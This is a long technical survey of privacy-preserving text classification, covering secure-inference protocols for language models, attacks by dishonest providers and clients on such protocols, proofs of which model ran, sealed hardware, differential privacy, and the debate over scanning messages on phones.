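*CipherPrune* (2025) notes that BOLT saves time by dropping half the tokens partway through, whatever the message or task. CipherPrune varies the number of dropped tokens with the message, which can save more time but may also reveal a little, because the remaining traffic then shows how many tokens were important enough to keep. The paper argues that what this reveals doesn't compromise the client's data.

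Later hybrid systems mostly reduce traffic. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to communicate less, which has also run a model with billions of parameters. Nimbus then ran BERT-base 2.7 to 5.9 times as fast as BumbleBee, with 60% less traffic. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) describes BLB, which joins neighbouring matrix steps so that the parties convert between encryption and shares less often. It reports that BLB uses 1/21 of BOLT's communication and half of BumbleBee's.

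*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the conversions themselves more efficient. The encryption scheme it uses, CKKS, stores complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Earlier hybrid systems used only the real part when converting, leaving half of every ciphertext empty. EncFormer fills both parts, halving the data for each conversion. It also arranges the packed numbers so that the output of one matrix step is in the order the next one needs.

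In the online steps computed on secret shares, EncFormer sent 30.4 times less data than BOLT, 2.6 times less than BumbleBee and 1.4 times less than BLB. Its total running time was on average 9.8, 2.1 and 1.3 times shorter than theirs, respectively. It ran on GPUs, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the unprotected model on three text-classification tests, including MRPC and a test that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

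### Using encryption alone

The third approach uses fully homomorphic encryption throughout. The provider does all the computing and has to replace every softmax, GELU and inverse square root with polynomials.

NEXUS, one such system, takes 52 seconds per token, averaged over a batch of 32 queries, to run a model with billions of parameters on four A100 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Das and colleagues put the time for a single query at about 28 minutes. Someone with one message to check has to wait that long, because the queries in a batch normally have to be encrypted under the same key, as in Cheon and colleagues' spam filter.

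For a smaller model, hybrid systems are only modestly faster than systems that use encryption alone. On BERT-base with the same underlying GPU software, the hybrid EncFormer was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer, two encryption-only systems.

All three approaches slow down on long messages, because attention compares every token with every other. In Dong and colleagues' tests on BERT-base, traffic rose from 4.9 to 26 gigabytes when the input grew from 64 to 256 tokens. A text message fits into 64 tokens, but an e-mail can run to many hundreds. In *FESC* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues replace attention with a state-space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Their model processed 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one A100, which is impressive for encrypted computation on a text that long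 but far too slow for filtering e-mail.

### One pass for a label, many for a reply

A classifier runs the model once per message, while a chatbot has to run it again for every token it writes. With PUMA, LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters) took 200 seconds to produce one token from an 8-token message and 365 seconds to produce two. At that rate, a 20-token reply would take nearly an hour. To classify messages with such a model, a provider can ask a question whose answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no".

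Classification also tolerates rounding errors better than text generation does. A small error changes the label only if the score was already close to the threshold, but in generated text one different token can change everything after it. Classification often doesn't need a very large model either. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and LLaMA-7B has more than 60 times as many.

### What the published figures add up to

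Das and colleagues audited 62 systems published from 2022 to July 2026 to find out how far their speeds can be compared. For each system, they recorded what it protects, which parties must be trusted, which model it runs, how closely it approximates that model, what its reported times include and what network it uses. They then checked whether each of the 1,891 possible pairs was a fair match.

Only one pair passed. One of its papers had rebuilt the other's system, NEXUS, and even those two disagree about whether to count the work on the client's device in the total time. Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 1,798 pairs, the papers contradict each other on at least one point, most often on which parties they trust. BOLT and BumbleBee, which papers often compare, fail only because of unreported details. For example, BOLT doesn't say whether its reported figures are averages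 over several queries.

The audit's categories are coarse, and stricter or looser ones would change the count, but its main conclusions don't depend on the exact number. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties, 4 guard against malicious ones, and 3 are unclear. Better cryptography contributed to the reported speedup in 49 papers, but in each of them something else also changed, such as the model or the hardware. The largest model anyone has run under full protection has 13 billion parameters, and that record has not changed since 2024. Larger models have been run only with designs that protect part of the computation or use a fraction of the model at a time.

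Das and colleagues also estimated what one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters would take, by extending each paper's own measurements.

| System | Conditions | Time at 7–13 billion parameters | Estimated time at 70 billion | Estimated data at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer, GPUs, preparation not counted | 23–38 s | 115 s | 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys |
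| PUMA | Three servers, 20-gigabit network | 164 s | 27 min | 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | Client and provider, no GPU | 832 s | 2.3 h | 18 GB |
| NEXUS, average over 32 queries | Encryption alone, four GPUs | 52 s | 7.6 min | Not estimated |
| NEXUS, one query | Encryption alone, four GPUs | 28 min | 4 h | Not estimated |

Each system makes different assumptions, so the rows are not a ranking. The PUMA row, for instance, gives the time for a further token after the model has processed the message. A classifier would take longer because it has to process the whole message in its only pass. Without protection, that pass takes tens of milliseconds. Sending SIGMA's keys would take about 20 minutes on a fast local network, much longer than the computation. The estimates are also based on models at least five times smaller, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

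### Shortcuts that gave the secrets away

Because the non-linear steps take so much time under encryption, some designs let the client compute them on unencrypted numbers. The provider shuffles the numbers first, so that the client sees the values but not their original positions. The client applies GELU to each number separately, so the order doesn't matter, and returns the results for the provider to put back in order.

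Shuffling does not fully protect the provider's weights, because the client still sees every value exactly and can choose its messages without breaking the protocol. Suppose one message gives the values 0.31, −1.20 and 2.75, and a slightly different message gives 2.76, 0.30 and −1.21 in a new order. The client can match each value with its closest neighbour and undo the change in order. After enough matched pairs, it has a set of ordinary equations whose unknowns are the provider's weights. It may not learn the original order, but a copied model works the same with its numbers in another order. Matching is harder with thousands of values, because many lie close together, but the client can send more messages.

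*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) examines this shortcut. Das and colleagues list attacks that recover the model's weights despite shuffling among the severe attacks of 2026. They also list attacks that reconstruct the message when the client runs the model's first layers and sends the hidden states to the provider. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof gives reason to expect such reconstruction.

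Both shortcuts fail the simulation test. A simulator given only the provider's model and the label can't generate the hidden states of the client's message, and one given only the client's message and the label can't generate the shuffled values. A designer who tried to write the security proof would have noticed this before any attack appeared.

### Compilers and special chips

Converting a model by hand to run on encrypted inputs takes a team of cryptographers, according to Kun. Kun's team at Google built HEIR to automate the work. HEIR is a compiler that turns a trained model into a program that runs the model on encrypted inputs. Google has published single-thread timings for four example models, none of which classifies text: a recommendation model, a credit-card fraud detector, a network intrusion detector and a spoken trigger word detector.

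A good compiler can save a lot of time by arranging the numbers more efficiently. Garimella and colleagues used another compiler, Orion, to compare two methods of multiplying an encrypted list by one of the large matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Rotating the packed numbers is slow under encryption, and the simpler method needed 24,579 rotations while the better one needed 272. Across the models they tested, the better method was up to 13.7 times as fast.

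PrivFT's classifier also ran 12 to 17 times as fast on a GPU as on ordinary processors. Kun names four companies that Google works with on chips built for homomorphic encryption and says the team plans to demonstrate the speed gains soon, so there are no measurements from that project yet. In tests by Garimella and colleagues, the processor did only about one arithmetic operation for every ten bytes it fetched from memory, so it spent most of its time waiting for data. A chip that only does the arithmetic faster would still have to wait for that data.

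## What the answer still reveals, and what a dishonest party can do

The simulation test checks that a protocol reveals nothing beyond the agreed output. It doesn't check whether that output is harmless or restrict the provider's choice of model, which determines what the output reveals about every message. Three hypothetical cases show how much harm this allows even when the protocol is flawless.

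### Secure protocols put to bad use

Suppose an employer's messaging app checks staff messages for signs of suicide risk and sends the label to the personnel department. The department never sees the messages, but it gets the information most people would least want it to have. The label is also unreliable. If 10 of 1,000 employees are at risk, and the classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 50 of the 59 people it flags are not at risk. With ordinary software, someone could read a flagged message and see that it quoted a song, but the encryption prevents that check. The same protocol could instead send the label to the employee, along with a helpline number.

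In the second case, the provider's lexicon has one entry, "union", with a weight of 1, and the classifier's intercept is −0.5. The score is 0.5 if the word is in the message and −0.5 if it isn't, so the label "positive" means that the client wrote "union". A client might become suspicious on seeing a lexicon of size 1, but padding the lexicon with fake entries, which protects honest providers, also hides its true size.

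In the third case, the provider scores the same message repeatedly with different lexicons. It gives each of 5,200 words a number and writes that number with 13 binary digits, which is enough because 2¹³ is 8,192. The first lexicon holds every word whose first digit is 1, the second every word whose second digit is 1, and so on. If "clinic" is number 2,000, or 0011111010000 in binary, and is the only one of the 5,200 words in the message, the answers are no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, no, no. The provider converts these answers back to 2,000 and looks up the word.

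If a message contains several listed words, a yes doesn't show which ones matched, because one match is enough. The provider can still find them by repeated halving, asking whether the message contains any of the first 2,600 listed words, then any of the first 1,300, and so on. Finding eight words this way takes a little over a hundred answers. No method can reliably do it in fewer than 84, since each answer gives at most one bit of information.

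In the protocol by Reich and colleagues, the provider enters its lexicon again for every message, as secret shares. It can therefore change the lexicon between messages without breaking the protocol's rules, and the client can't notice the change.

### Pretzel's reply

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no technical defence against a provider that follows the protocol but designs Pretzel's topic model to recover a particular e-mail. The provider could attach a different person's name to each of the 2,208 topics, and could then learn from the answer whose name the e-mail contains. Pretzel happens to make this harder, because the provider's model chooses only among some 20 candidate topics that a public classifier has picked on the client's device. But the design allows the provider to supply that classifier too.

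They reply that the provider learns only a few bits from each e-mail and that clients can opt out of topic extraction, perhaps by paying for the service. They add that a provider that misused the model on a large share of its clients would make the model useless for advertising. But they concede that most people keep the default settings, so a determined provider could still target particular clients.

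Limiting the number of bits revealed per e-mail protects less than it seems to. For someone who gets 150 e-mails a day, 11 bits each add up to about 75 kilobytes a year, and a single bit can reveal whether that person is looking for another job. The argument that cheating would reduce a provider's advertising income applies only if the provider corrupts the whole model. A provider could leave 2,207 topics intact and turn the one on labour relations into a search for a particular union. It would then lose almost no income and could search everybody's mail.

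Opting out has a different weakness. A client who can't see the model can't know there is something to opt out of, and a school or employer may not allow it anyway. The reply seems adequate when the provider is a company with a reputation to protect and no interest in any one person's mail. It does little to reassure someone who fears the provider or a government that can give the provider orders.

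### Holding the provider to one question

The simplest remedy is to give the label only to the client, which defeats all three schemes. It doesn't suit hate-speech moderation or school alerts, where someone else is supposed to act on the label. It also fails if the app reveals the label to the provider, for example by moving spam into a folder that it synchronises with the provider's server.

If the provider receives the label, the client's device can refuse to score a message twice. Gupta and colleagues need this rule because a provider could deliver the same e-mail several times and collect an answer each time. In their design, the device keeps counters for each sender to detect duplicates. Senders also have to sign their mail, because otherwise an attacker could use up a counter with forgeries and block the real messages. The rule stops the provider from running 13 lexicons on one message.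 But e-mail replies usually quote the thread below them, so a conversation with 13 replies lets the provider run at least 13 lexicons on the text of its first message. The rule also doesn't stop the provider from using a lexicon of one word.

The provider can also commit to one model by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and a random number, for example with a hash function. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the provider can't later produce different weights that fit it. If all clients require the provider to use weights that match the same code, it can't switch lexicons between messages or use a special one for a particular person.

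This conflicts with a defence that Gupta and colleagues suggest, in which the provider revises the spam model from time to time and keeps different versions of it so that spammers learn less. Some updates are unavoidable because spam changes. If the provider publishes each new code in a public log and clients' devices never rescore old messages, it is harder for the provider to use updates to ask a series of questions about the same message.

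A commitment shows only that the model hasn't changed, and a model that flags messages about a union can stay the same for years, so somebody has to inspect the model itself. An auditor sworn to secrecy could read 700 words and their weights in an afternoon, recompute the commitment and sign it. Nobody can check the millions of weights in a language model that way. The auditor can test such a model on many messages, but one trained to react to a single rare phrase would pass unless the auditor happened to try that phrase.

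### Proving which model ran

After an audit, the provider could still run a different model. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out because it convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual statement for a language model, which is that a published design, run on a given input with the weights the provider has committed to, gives a given output. The weights stay hidden, and the statement doesn't cover what they do. A provider could therefore commit to trivial weights, the weakness the paper's title refers to, or to weights that detect one particular name, and every proof would still be valid.

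Proofs for language models take a long time to make. One pass through GPT-2 involves more than 100 million multiplications, and functions such as softmax don't translate directly into the arithmetic that proofs use, as *NanoZK* (2026) explains. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a more general tool took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A classifier needs only one pass per message, so proofs delay it less than they delay a chatbot.

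The lightweight method verifies an answer in 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but it checks only the values along a path through the network. It also has to send the client the weights on that path, which a provider with a secret filter may not accept. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds only 0.97% to the provider's running time for LLaMA 2. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs about a sample of the model's matrix products. Each proof applies a new mask to the numbers that depend on the weights, so issuing many proofs doesn't gradually expose the model.

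A NanoZK proof shows which model ran without revealing the weights to the client, but the provider still reads the message. Secure inference hides the message but gives an outsider no evidence of which model ran. Combining the two requires proving a computation that neither party can see in full, which takes more work than either method alone. This should be manageable for a word list, because the proof covers a few hundred multiplications and an auditor can read the list. Both the audit and the proof remain unsolved in practice for a language model.

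A provider might also save money by running a poorer model than the one it promised, a case that *Fusion* (2022) addresses. Clients who receive the labels can test for this without a cryptographic proof by mixing in messages whose correct labels they know. The provider can't tell these from real messages if they are similar in length and timing. The test won't reveal a search word that the provider has hidden in the model.

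### What a client can learn from the answers

The client can learn about the provider's model too. Suppose the invented spam model returned its score. An empty message scores −2.5, which is the intercept. The message "free" scores −1.3, so "free" has a weight of 1.2. After seven messages the client knows the intercept and all six weights. In general, n + 1 suitable messages give n + 1 equations, enough to solve for n weights and the intercept.

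This assumes that the client knows which words are on the list, but the client can learn that from scores too. A dictionary of 200,000 words fits into 2,500 messages of 80 words each. Any message that doesn't score −2.5 contains a listed word, and the client can find that word and its weight by repeatedly halving the message. Finding all the words and weights in a 369-word lexicon takes about 5,000 messages in total.

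The health-misinformation system by Kaur and colleagues uses 1,324 features and sends the client an exact score, apart from small rounding errors. A client that encrypts feature lists it chose itself could recover the weights with 1,325 queries. At the reported 122 milliseconds each, that would take under three minutes.

Labels reveal much less. Each one carries at most one bit, so learning 700 weights to 10-bit accuracy takes at least 7,000 labels. With the SMS filter's limit of 200 labels a day per account, that would take at least 35 days with one account, or one day with 35 accounts.

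A spammer, though, needs only a wording that gets through, not the weights. The prize message scores 0.7. The spammer adds one common word at a time, checks the label, and eventually finds that "meeting" changes it to "not spam". One account can try 1,000 words in five days.

Encryption doesn't cause this problem, since an unencrypted filter returns the same labels, but it makes the problem harder to catch. A provider that can read the messages would notice someone submitting the same offer a thousand times with one word changed each time, whereas a provider that can't read them can only count them.

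### Clients that break the protocol

The discussion so far has assumed that the client follows the protocol, as do most of the language-model systems that Das and colleagues audited. There are good reasons to doubt this of clients in particular. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out in their *MUSE* slides that a service has one server but many clients, who have different incentives and can easily stay anonymous. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) add in *RobPI* that a provider caught cheating faces public consequences, and that one bad client is enough to cause harm.

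Cheating can be very easy, because an honest-but-curious protocol does not stop the client from changing its share of the score before the sign test. In the scoring example, the client and the provider held shares of 200 and 63, which add to 7 modulo 256. If the client replaces its 200 with 193, the total is 0, which still counts as spam. With 192 the total is −1 and the label changes, so the true score must be 7. By halving the range of possible scores each time, the client can find any score with eight labels. The protocol was supposed to release one bit per message, but repeating it with altered shares reveals the exact score, and the client can work out the weights from such scores.

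*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on neural networks. These networks alternate weighted sums with a function such as ReLU, which destroys information and so makes the network hard to copy. Without it, the whole network would amount to one set of linear equations. In many protocols, both parties hold shares of each ReLU's inputs and outputs.

Suppose a hidden value is −3, which ReLU should turn into 0. The client secretly adds 50 to its share, so ReLU receives 47 and returns it unchanged because it is positive. The client then subtracts 50 from its share of the result, and the network continues with −3 as if there had been no ReLU. By doing this at the ReLUs it chooses, the client can reduce the network to equations that it can solve.

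The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier one, which used only the network's answers. According to the slides, it recovers the weights exactly instead of approximately, and it worked on networks 100 times deeper than before. The number of queries grows with the number of weights, so copying a language model this way would still take an enormous number of queries. The networks were image classifiers, but GELU treats large positive numbers in much the same way, so the attack would probably work on language models too.

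### What stronger protocols cost

The researchers' remedy, also called Muse, attaches a check value to each of the client's shares. In a toy version, the provider picks two secret numbers, 7 and 20. For a share of 30, the client receives the check value 7 × 30 + 20 = 230 without learning either secret number. To claim a share of 80 instead, the client would need the check value 580, which it can't calculate. With realistically large numbers, a guess almost never succeeds. A further protocol gives the client the garbled-circuit labels for its input only if that input passes the check.

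Once the message arrived, Muse was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than an equivalent protocol for honest clients and sent 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead comes from the preparation beforehand, where the communication overhead is twentyfold, according to the slides.

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reported 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and up to 11.4 times the speed. It also outperformed the best protocol for honest parties at the time. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu) then reduced SIMC's communication by up to 94% and its running time by up to 43%. Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC may leak values from inside the model if a programmer combines it with certain standard ways of speeding up garbled circuits. A provider therefore has to check the software it runs as well as the published proof.

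All three systems deal with cheating clients and were built mainly for image networks. Two newer ones handle language models and guard against cheating more generally. The three-party system by Cheng and colleagues ran a transformer block up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier protocols of equal strength, with up to 4.3 times less communication. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running up to 18.9 times as fast as existing frameworks, with up to 103 times less communication. Its traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties instead of the square of that number. These are best cases, but protection against cheating no longer seems to be the main reason private language models are slow.

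Even a perfect protocol of this kind lets a client send carefully chosen messages. Xue and colleagues studied this type of attack on image classifiers that return scores. Their attacker changes an image slightly, keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls, and repeats until the classifier mislabels the image. This took 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

Their defence adds random noise to the scores. If a change lowers the true score by 0.02 and each answer carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker sees the score move in the wrong direction about 39% of the time. An attacker could repeat each query and average the noise away, so the researchers suggest adding noise whose average isn't zero in the last two layers. The defence reduced the attack's success rate by about 92% and made attackers use more than ten times as many queries. These figures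 don't apply to text, because a spammer can't change a word by a tiny amount the way an attacker changes a pixel. Returning only the label is simpler, and it hides the score changes that the attack relies on.

### Leaks outside the mathematics

Das and colleagues note that a system can hide both the message and the model but still reveal the number of tokens, the batch size and the volume of traffic. Some of the papers they audited include such leaks in their security analysis, some explicitly exclude them, and others don't mention them.

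Padding hides a message's length in the traffic, but the time the client's device takes to process the message can still reveal it. In Pretzel, an e-mail with 200 features takes the device about 14 milliseconds and one with 5,000 takes about 350, so a provider that times the reply can estimate the length. The device can prevent this by delaying every reply to match the time the longest e-mail would take.

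The timing of requests can also hint at who is talking to whom. Suppose a messaging app hides this, but the sender's phone requests a label when a message leaves and the recipient's phone requests one when it arrives. If the same two phones keep making requests within a second of each other, the provider can guess that their owners are talking. Random delays and fake requests would obscure the pattern, but delaying a scam warning by an hour would make it much less useful.

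Pretzel doesn't hide who sends mail to whom. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining it with an anonymity system in future. That would make it harder to enforce another safeguard, the limit of 200 labels a day for each client, because the provider couldn't recognise its clients.

A trusted initializer could help the provider read messages even after the protocol ends. If the provider keeps its records of the exchange and the initializer keeps its random numbers, anyone who obtains both years later, by theft or court order, can decode the old messages. Nothing in the traffic would show that the two had cooperated. A dishonest initializer could also corrupt labels, without seeing any data, by handing out faulty triples in which c isn't the product of a and b.

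### Judging the claim "we never see your messages"

The employer who receives the label "suicidal" could make this claim truthfully. Researchers often state the limits of their systems. *CryptoGen* (2026), for instance, describes a system for generating text under encryption and states that it assumes the server follows the protocol. The system does not cover malicious behaviour, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) or proof that the computation was correct. Anyone judging a company's claim needs the same information, and the questions below are a way to get it.

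| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What does the provider receive? | Secret shares, or encrypted data that it has no key for | Hashes, embeddings or "anonymised" text |
| Who gets the answer? | The client, or a named recipient the client agreed to | "Partners", or a recipient who can change without notice |
| How detailed is it? | A label | A score or a confidence value |
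| Can the model differ from person to person? | No, everyone can check the same published commitment | Nobody outside the company can tell |
| Who has examined the model? | An independent auditor who signed that commitment | Only the company |
| How often can the provider score one message? | Once, and the client's device enforces the limit | As often as the server asks |
| What if someone breaks the rules? | The security proof covers cheating by named parties | The proof assumes honest-but-curious parties and the company doesn't mention it |
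| Does the system rely on a third party? | No, or on one that is independent and deletes its random numbers | A subsidiary or contractor of the provider |
| What can the provider still observe? | A specific list, such as the time of each request, with padding for length | "Only metadata" |
| What happens after an alarm? | The text stays on the device unless the client reports it | The full message goes to a review queue |
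| Where do the training messages come from? | Volunteers or public collections, with a stated deletion date | Users' own messages, kept indefinitely |
| Who can inspect the app? | Anyone, because the code is public and matches the installed version | Only the provider, which can also update it silently |

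## Choosing between cryptography, the user's device, sealed hardware and altered text

Labeling one short message under encryption takes about half a minute and several gigabytes of traffic with a language model the size of BERT-base. A recent phone can run a model more than 20 times as large without sending anything off the device, so many filters should run there. But some providers won't put their model on a phone, and some messages never pass through an app that could check them. In those cases, the provider can process the message inside sealed hardware, or the client can alter the text before sending it, though the client has to trust something different with each option.

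### Keeping the classifier on the phone

Google added scam detection to its Messages app in March 2025. A model on the phone checks conversations with people outside the user's contacts and warns of suspicious patterns, such as a job offer that turns into a request for money. Google says the processing stays on the phone. If the user reports the conversation, the app sends Google the sender's details and the recent messages with that sender, and the phone company may get them too.

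iPhones also sort texts from unknown senders, and clients can install filter apps from other companies. iOS gives such an app the text and the sender's number but no network access of its own. An app that wants help from its maker's server has to ask iOS to pass the query on, and iOS leaves out the client's number. The message itself still leaves the phone, so "runs on your device" is not always the whole story. Tapping "Report Junk" sends the message and the sender's details to Apple.

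A classifier that runs entirely on the phone avoids most of the leaks described so far. The provider receives no requests, so it can't record their time or length, and it doesn't learn the label. The client still has to trust the app not to copy the text, but every protocol in the earlier sections requires the same trust.

The provider bears the main risk, because anyone with a phone can extract the model from it. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos for known child abuse images with NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a short code. Within two weeks, a developer had found a version of the network in an existing release of iOS and rebuilt it, and others had made two different pictures with the same code. Apple said that version wasn't final. A spammer with a copied text filter can test a million wordings overnight, whereas a server could limit them to 200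 labels a day.

The phone's memory also limits the model's size. A model with three billion parameters, about the size of Apple's on-device language model, takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Only recent and fairly expensive phones can spare that much memory, so people with old phones may get a weaker filter or none.

### Sealed hardware and the proof of what runs inside

An enclave lets a provider run a large model on its own servers without, in theory, being able to read the data the model processes. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features that are too demanding to run on an iPhone. In 2025, WhatsApp introduced Private Processing, which summarises unread messages and suggests wording, and Google introduced Private AI Compute. The companies did not introduce these systems to filter messages, but a classifier would run in the same way.

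The client's phone needs evidence that it is talking to a real enclave running the right software. It gets this through remote attestation:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each processor and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it has loaded. Changing one line of the program would give a different hash.
3. The enclave makes its own pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a statement that contains the hash and the enclave's public key.
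4. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then looks for the hash in a public log of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the message so that only this enclave can read it.

This shows which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so somebody has to examine the software behind the published hash. Apple releases its server software for researchers to inspect. The three systems also route requests through an outside relay that hides the client's internet address, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't easily steer a particular person's messages to it.

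Step 3 depends on the processor's secret key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device built from under $1,000 worth of parts and placed between a server's processor and its memory chips. The processors they tested encrypt what they write to memory, but the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The researchers could therefore recognise repeated values, much as a provider recognises hashed words, and they used this to recover attestation keys from Intel machines. On AMD machines they recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the attestation keys, which a separate processor holds. Someone with an Intel attestation key can sign a statement for software that isn't in an enclave, and the phone will accept it.

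Other attacks need no physical access to the hardware. StackWarp, published in January 2026, let anyone who controlled an AMD server interfere with a protected program running on it, until AMD issued a fix.

Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to stop people who can open the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about other customers. It matters much more for private messages, because the enclave is supposed to keep out the provider and any government that orders the provider to cooperate, and both can get physical access to the machine. An enclave still protects against ordinary theft, curious staff and careless logs, and it adds little running time compared with cryptography.

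### Removing names and adding noise

The client's device could also remove the revealing parts of a text and send the rest in readable form. Software can delete or replace names, places and numbers, but experiments by Staab and colleagues showed that a language model can still infer a lot from what remains. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much anyone can learn from the result. The device adds randomness, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. For any two possible inputs, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other.

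For a feature vector, the device can keep each 0 or 1 with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and flip it otherwise. With ε = 1, it flips 27% of the entries. A 369-word lexicon would then get about 99 wrong entries, while a typical text message has at most eight words that could be on the list, so the errors would far outnumber the real matches. With ε = 5, only two or three entries are wrong, but the protection is weak. If 1 message in 100 contains "clinic", a reported 1 for that word raises the chance that the message really contains it from 1% to 60%, compared with under 3% when ε = 1.

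Meisenbacher and colleagues measured this trade-off for whole texts. They altered the Reddit comments and tweets in several ways and retrained their hate-speech detector each time. The table gives the percentage of correct labels and how often a classifier could identify the author from the detector's embedding. The "guessing" row gives the results of labelling every text harmless and always naming the most frequent author.

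| Text sent | Correct labels, Reddit (25 authors) | Correct labels, Twitter | Author named, Reddit (25 authors) | Author named, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 91.0% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| Names replaced (Presidio) | 90.2% | 87.6% | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Words swapped at random (SanText, ε = 1 per word) | 77.6% | 69.7% | 11.8% | 49.4% |
| Rewritten with noise (DP-BART, ε = 1,000) | 70.0% | 69.6% | 4.8% | 48.5% |
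| Mostly hate-speech cues kept (AgnoSpeech) | 89.3% | 85.6% | 22.7% | 75.1% |
| Guessing | about 68% | about 70% | 8.2% | 53.1% |

Replacing names barely affected the labels. The small gain on Reddit amounts to about three of the 231 test comments, which is too few to be meaningful. Replacing names also barely protected the authors. Across all the name-removing tools, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about five.

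The methods with differential privacy lost between 8 and 21 points. On Twitter, the two in the table did no better than a program that calls every tweet harmless, so they hid who wrote the tweets by destroying what the tweets said. A setting of ε = 1,000 guarantees practically nothing, because the bound on what can leak grows with e^ε, and e^1,000 has 435 digits. Any protection that method gave therefore came from garbling the text.

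The researchers also tried to identify authors with a model trained on the original texts. Name removal reduced its score on tweets from 87% to about 11%. This drop overstates the protection, because an attacker could score far higher than 11% by always naming the most frequent author. The 83.5% in the table, from an attacker who learns from the altered versions, is a better measure of the risk.

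AgnoSpeech, the paper's own method, does better because it chooses which words to keep based on what the classifier needs. It removes direct identifiers, keeps the 60% of words that matter most for detecting hate speech and puts some of the others back at random to keep the text readable. On Reddit this almost halved the rate at which authors could be identified, without reducing accuracy. However, the device needs a list of which words matter. A provider that shares such a list reveals something very like its lexicon, and could instead let the phone do the scoring.

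### What companies encrypt today

A very large number of phones already use cryptographic protection, but for looking things up. When an unknown number rings an iPhone, a caller-ID app can send an encrypted query to its maker's server, which returns the caller's name without learning the number. Apple's Photos app does something closer to classification. To recognise a landmark, the phone computes an embedding of part of the picture and encrypts it, and Apple's server compares it with a database under homomorphic encryption. The design resembles the health-misinformation classifier by Kaur and colleagues, but handles pictures instead of text. When people noticed the feature around the end of 2024, some objected that Apple had switched it on without asking, and proving the system secure doesn't resolve that complaint.

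Google has comparable tools. Kun lists private set membership (which checks whether an item is on a list without revealing the item), private information retrieval and enclaves.

No large messenger has announced that it uses secure inference to classify message text. WhatsApp and Google Messages check for scams on the phone. A lookup takes one query against a list, while a language model takes billions of operations, and companies that can run a small model on the phone have little reason to pay for the extra computation.

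### The dispute over scanning on phones

Software that warns a user about scams could also report its findings to someone else. "Client-side scanning" usually refers to this kind of reporting, in which a phone checks messages or pictures before encryption and alerts the provider or the police. Governments have mostly proposed it for detecting child sexual abuse material. Warning the user and reporting to others use nearly the same technology, so the debate is mainly about who receives the results and who decides what to look for.

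People who work in child protection point out that many investigations into child sexual abuse start with a provider's report. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* puts the share at up to 80% of criminal investigations, and says that reports of grooming, in which adults approach children online for abuse, have grown more than thirtyfold in five years. When the EU's legal basis for voluntary scanning was about to lapse in spring 2026, Europol's director expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Providers' reports come largely from services that can read their users' messages, so the figures show what could be lost as messengers adopt end-to-end encryption, but not how well scanning on phones would replace the lost reports.

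*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by 14 researchers in cryptography and computer security, is the best-known case against scanning on phones. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises its argument as being that such scanning amounts to bulk interception, spread across everyone's devices. The researchers also argued that a scanner built for one kind of content can easily search for another after an update, and that users can't check what is on a secret list. Criminals can study the software on their own phones and learn to avoid it, and attackers might exploit it on everyone else's.

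Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence and cyber security, replied in 2022 that they had found no reason why scanning on phones couldn't be done safely in many situations. They suggested having several independent child-protection groups vouch for the list, so that no single government could add to it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, wrote in 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy.

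Apple's 2021 plan included much of this. It would have used only image codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and a form of private set intersection would have hidden matches until an account had about 30 of them. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later warned that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. The cryptography limited who could see the pictures, but not what a future government might order Apple to look for.

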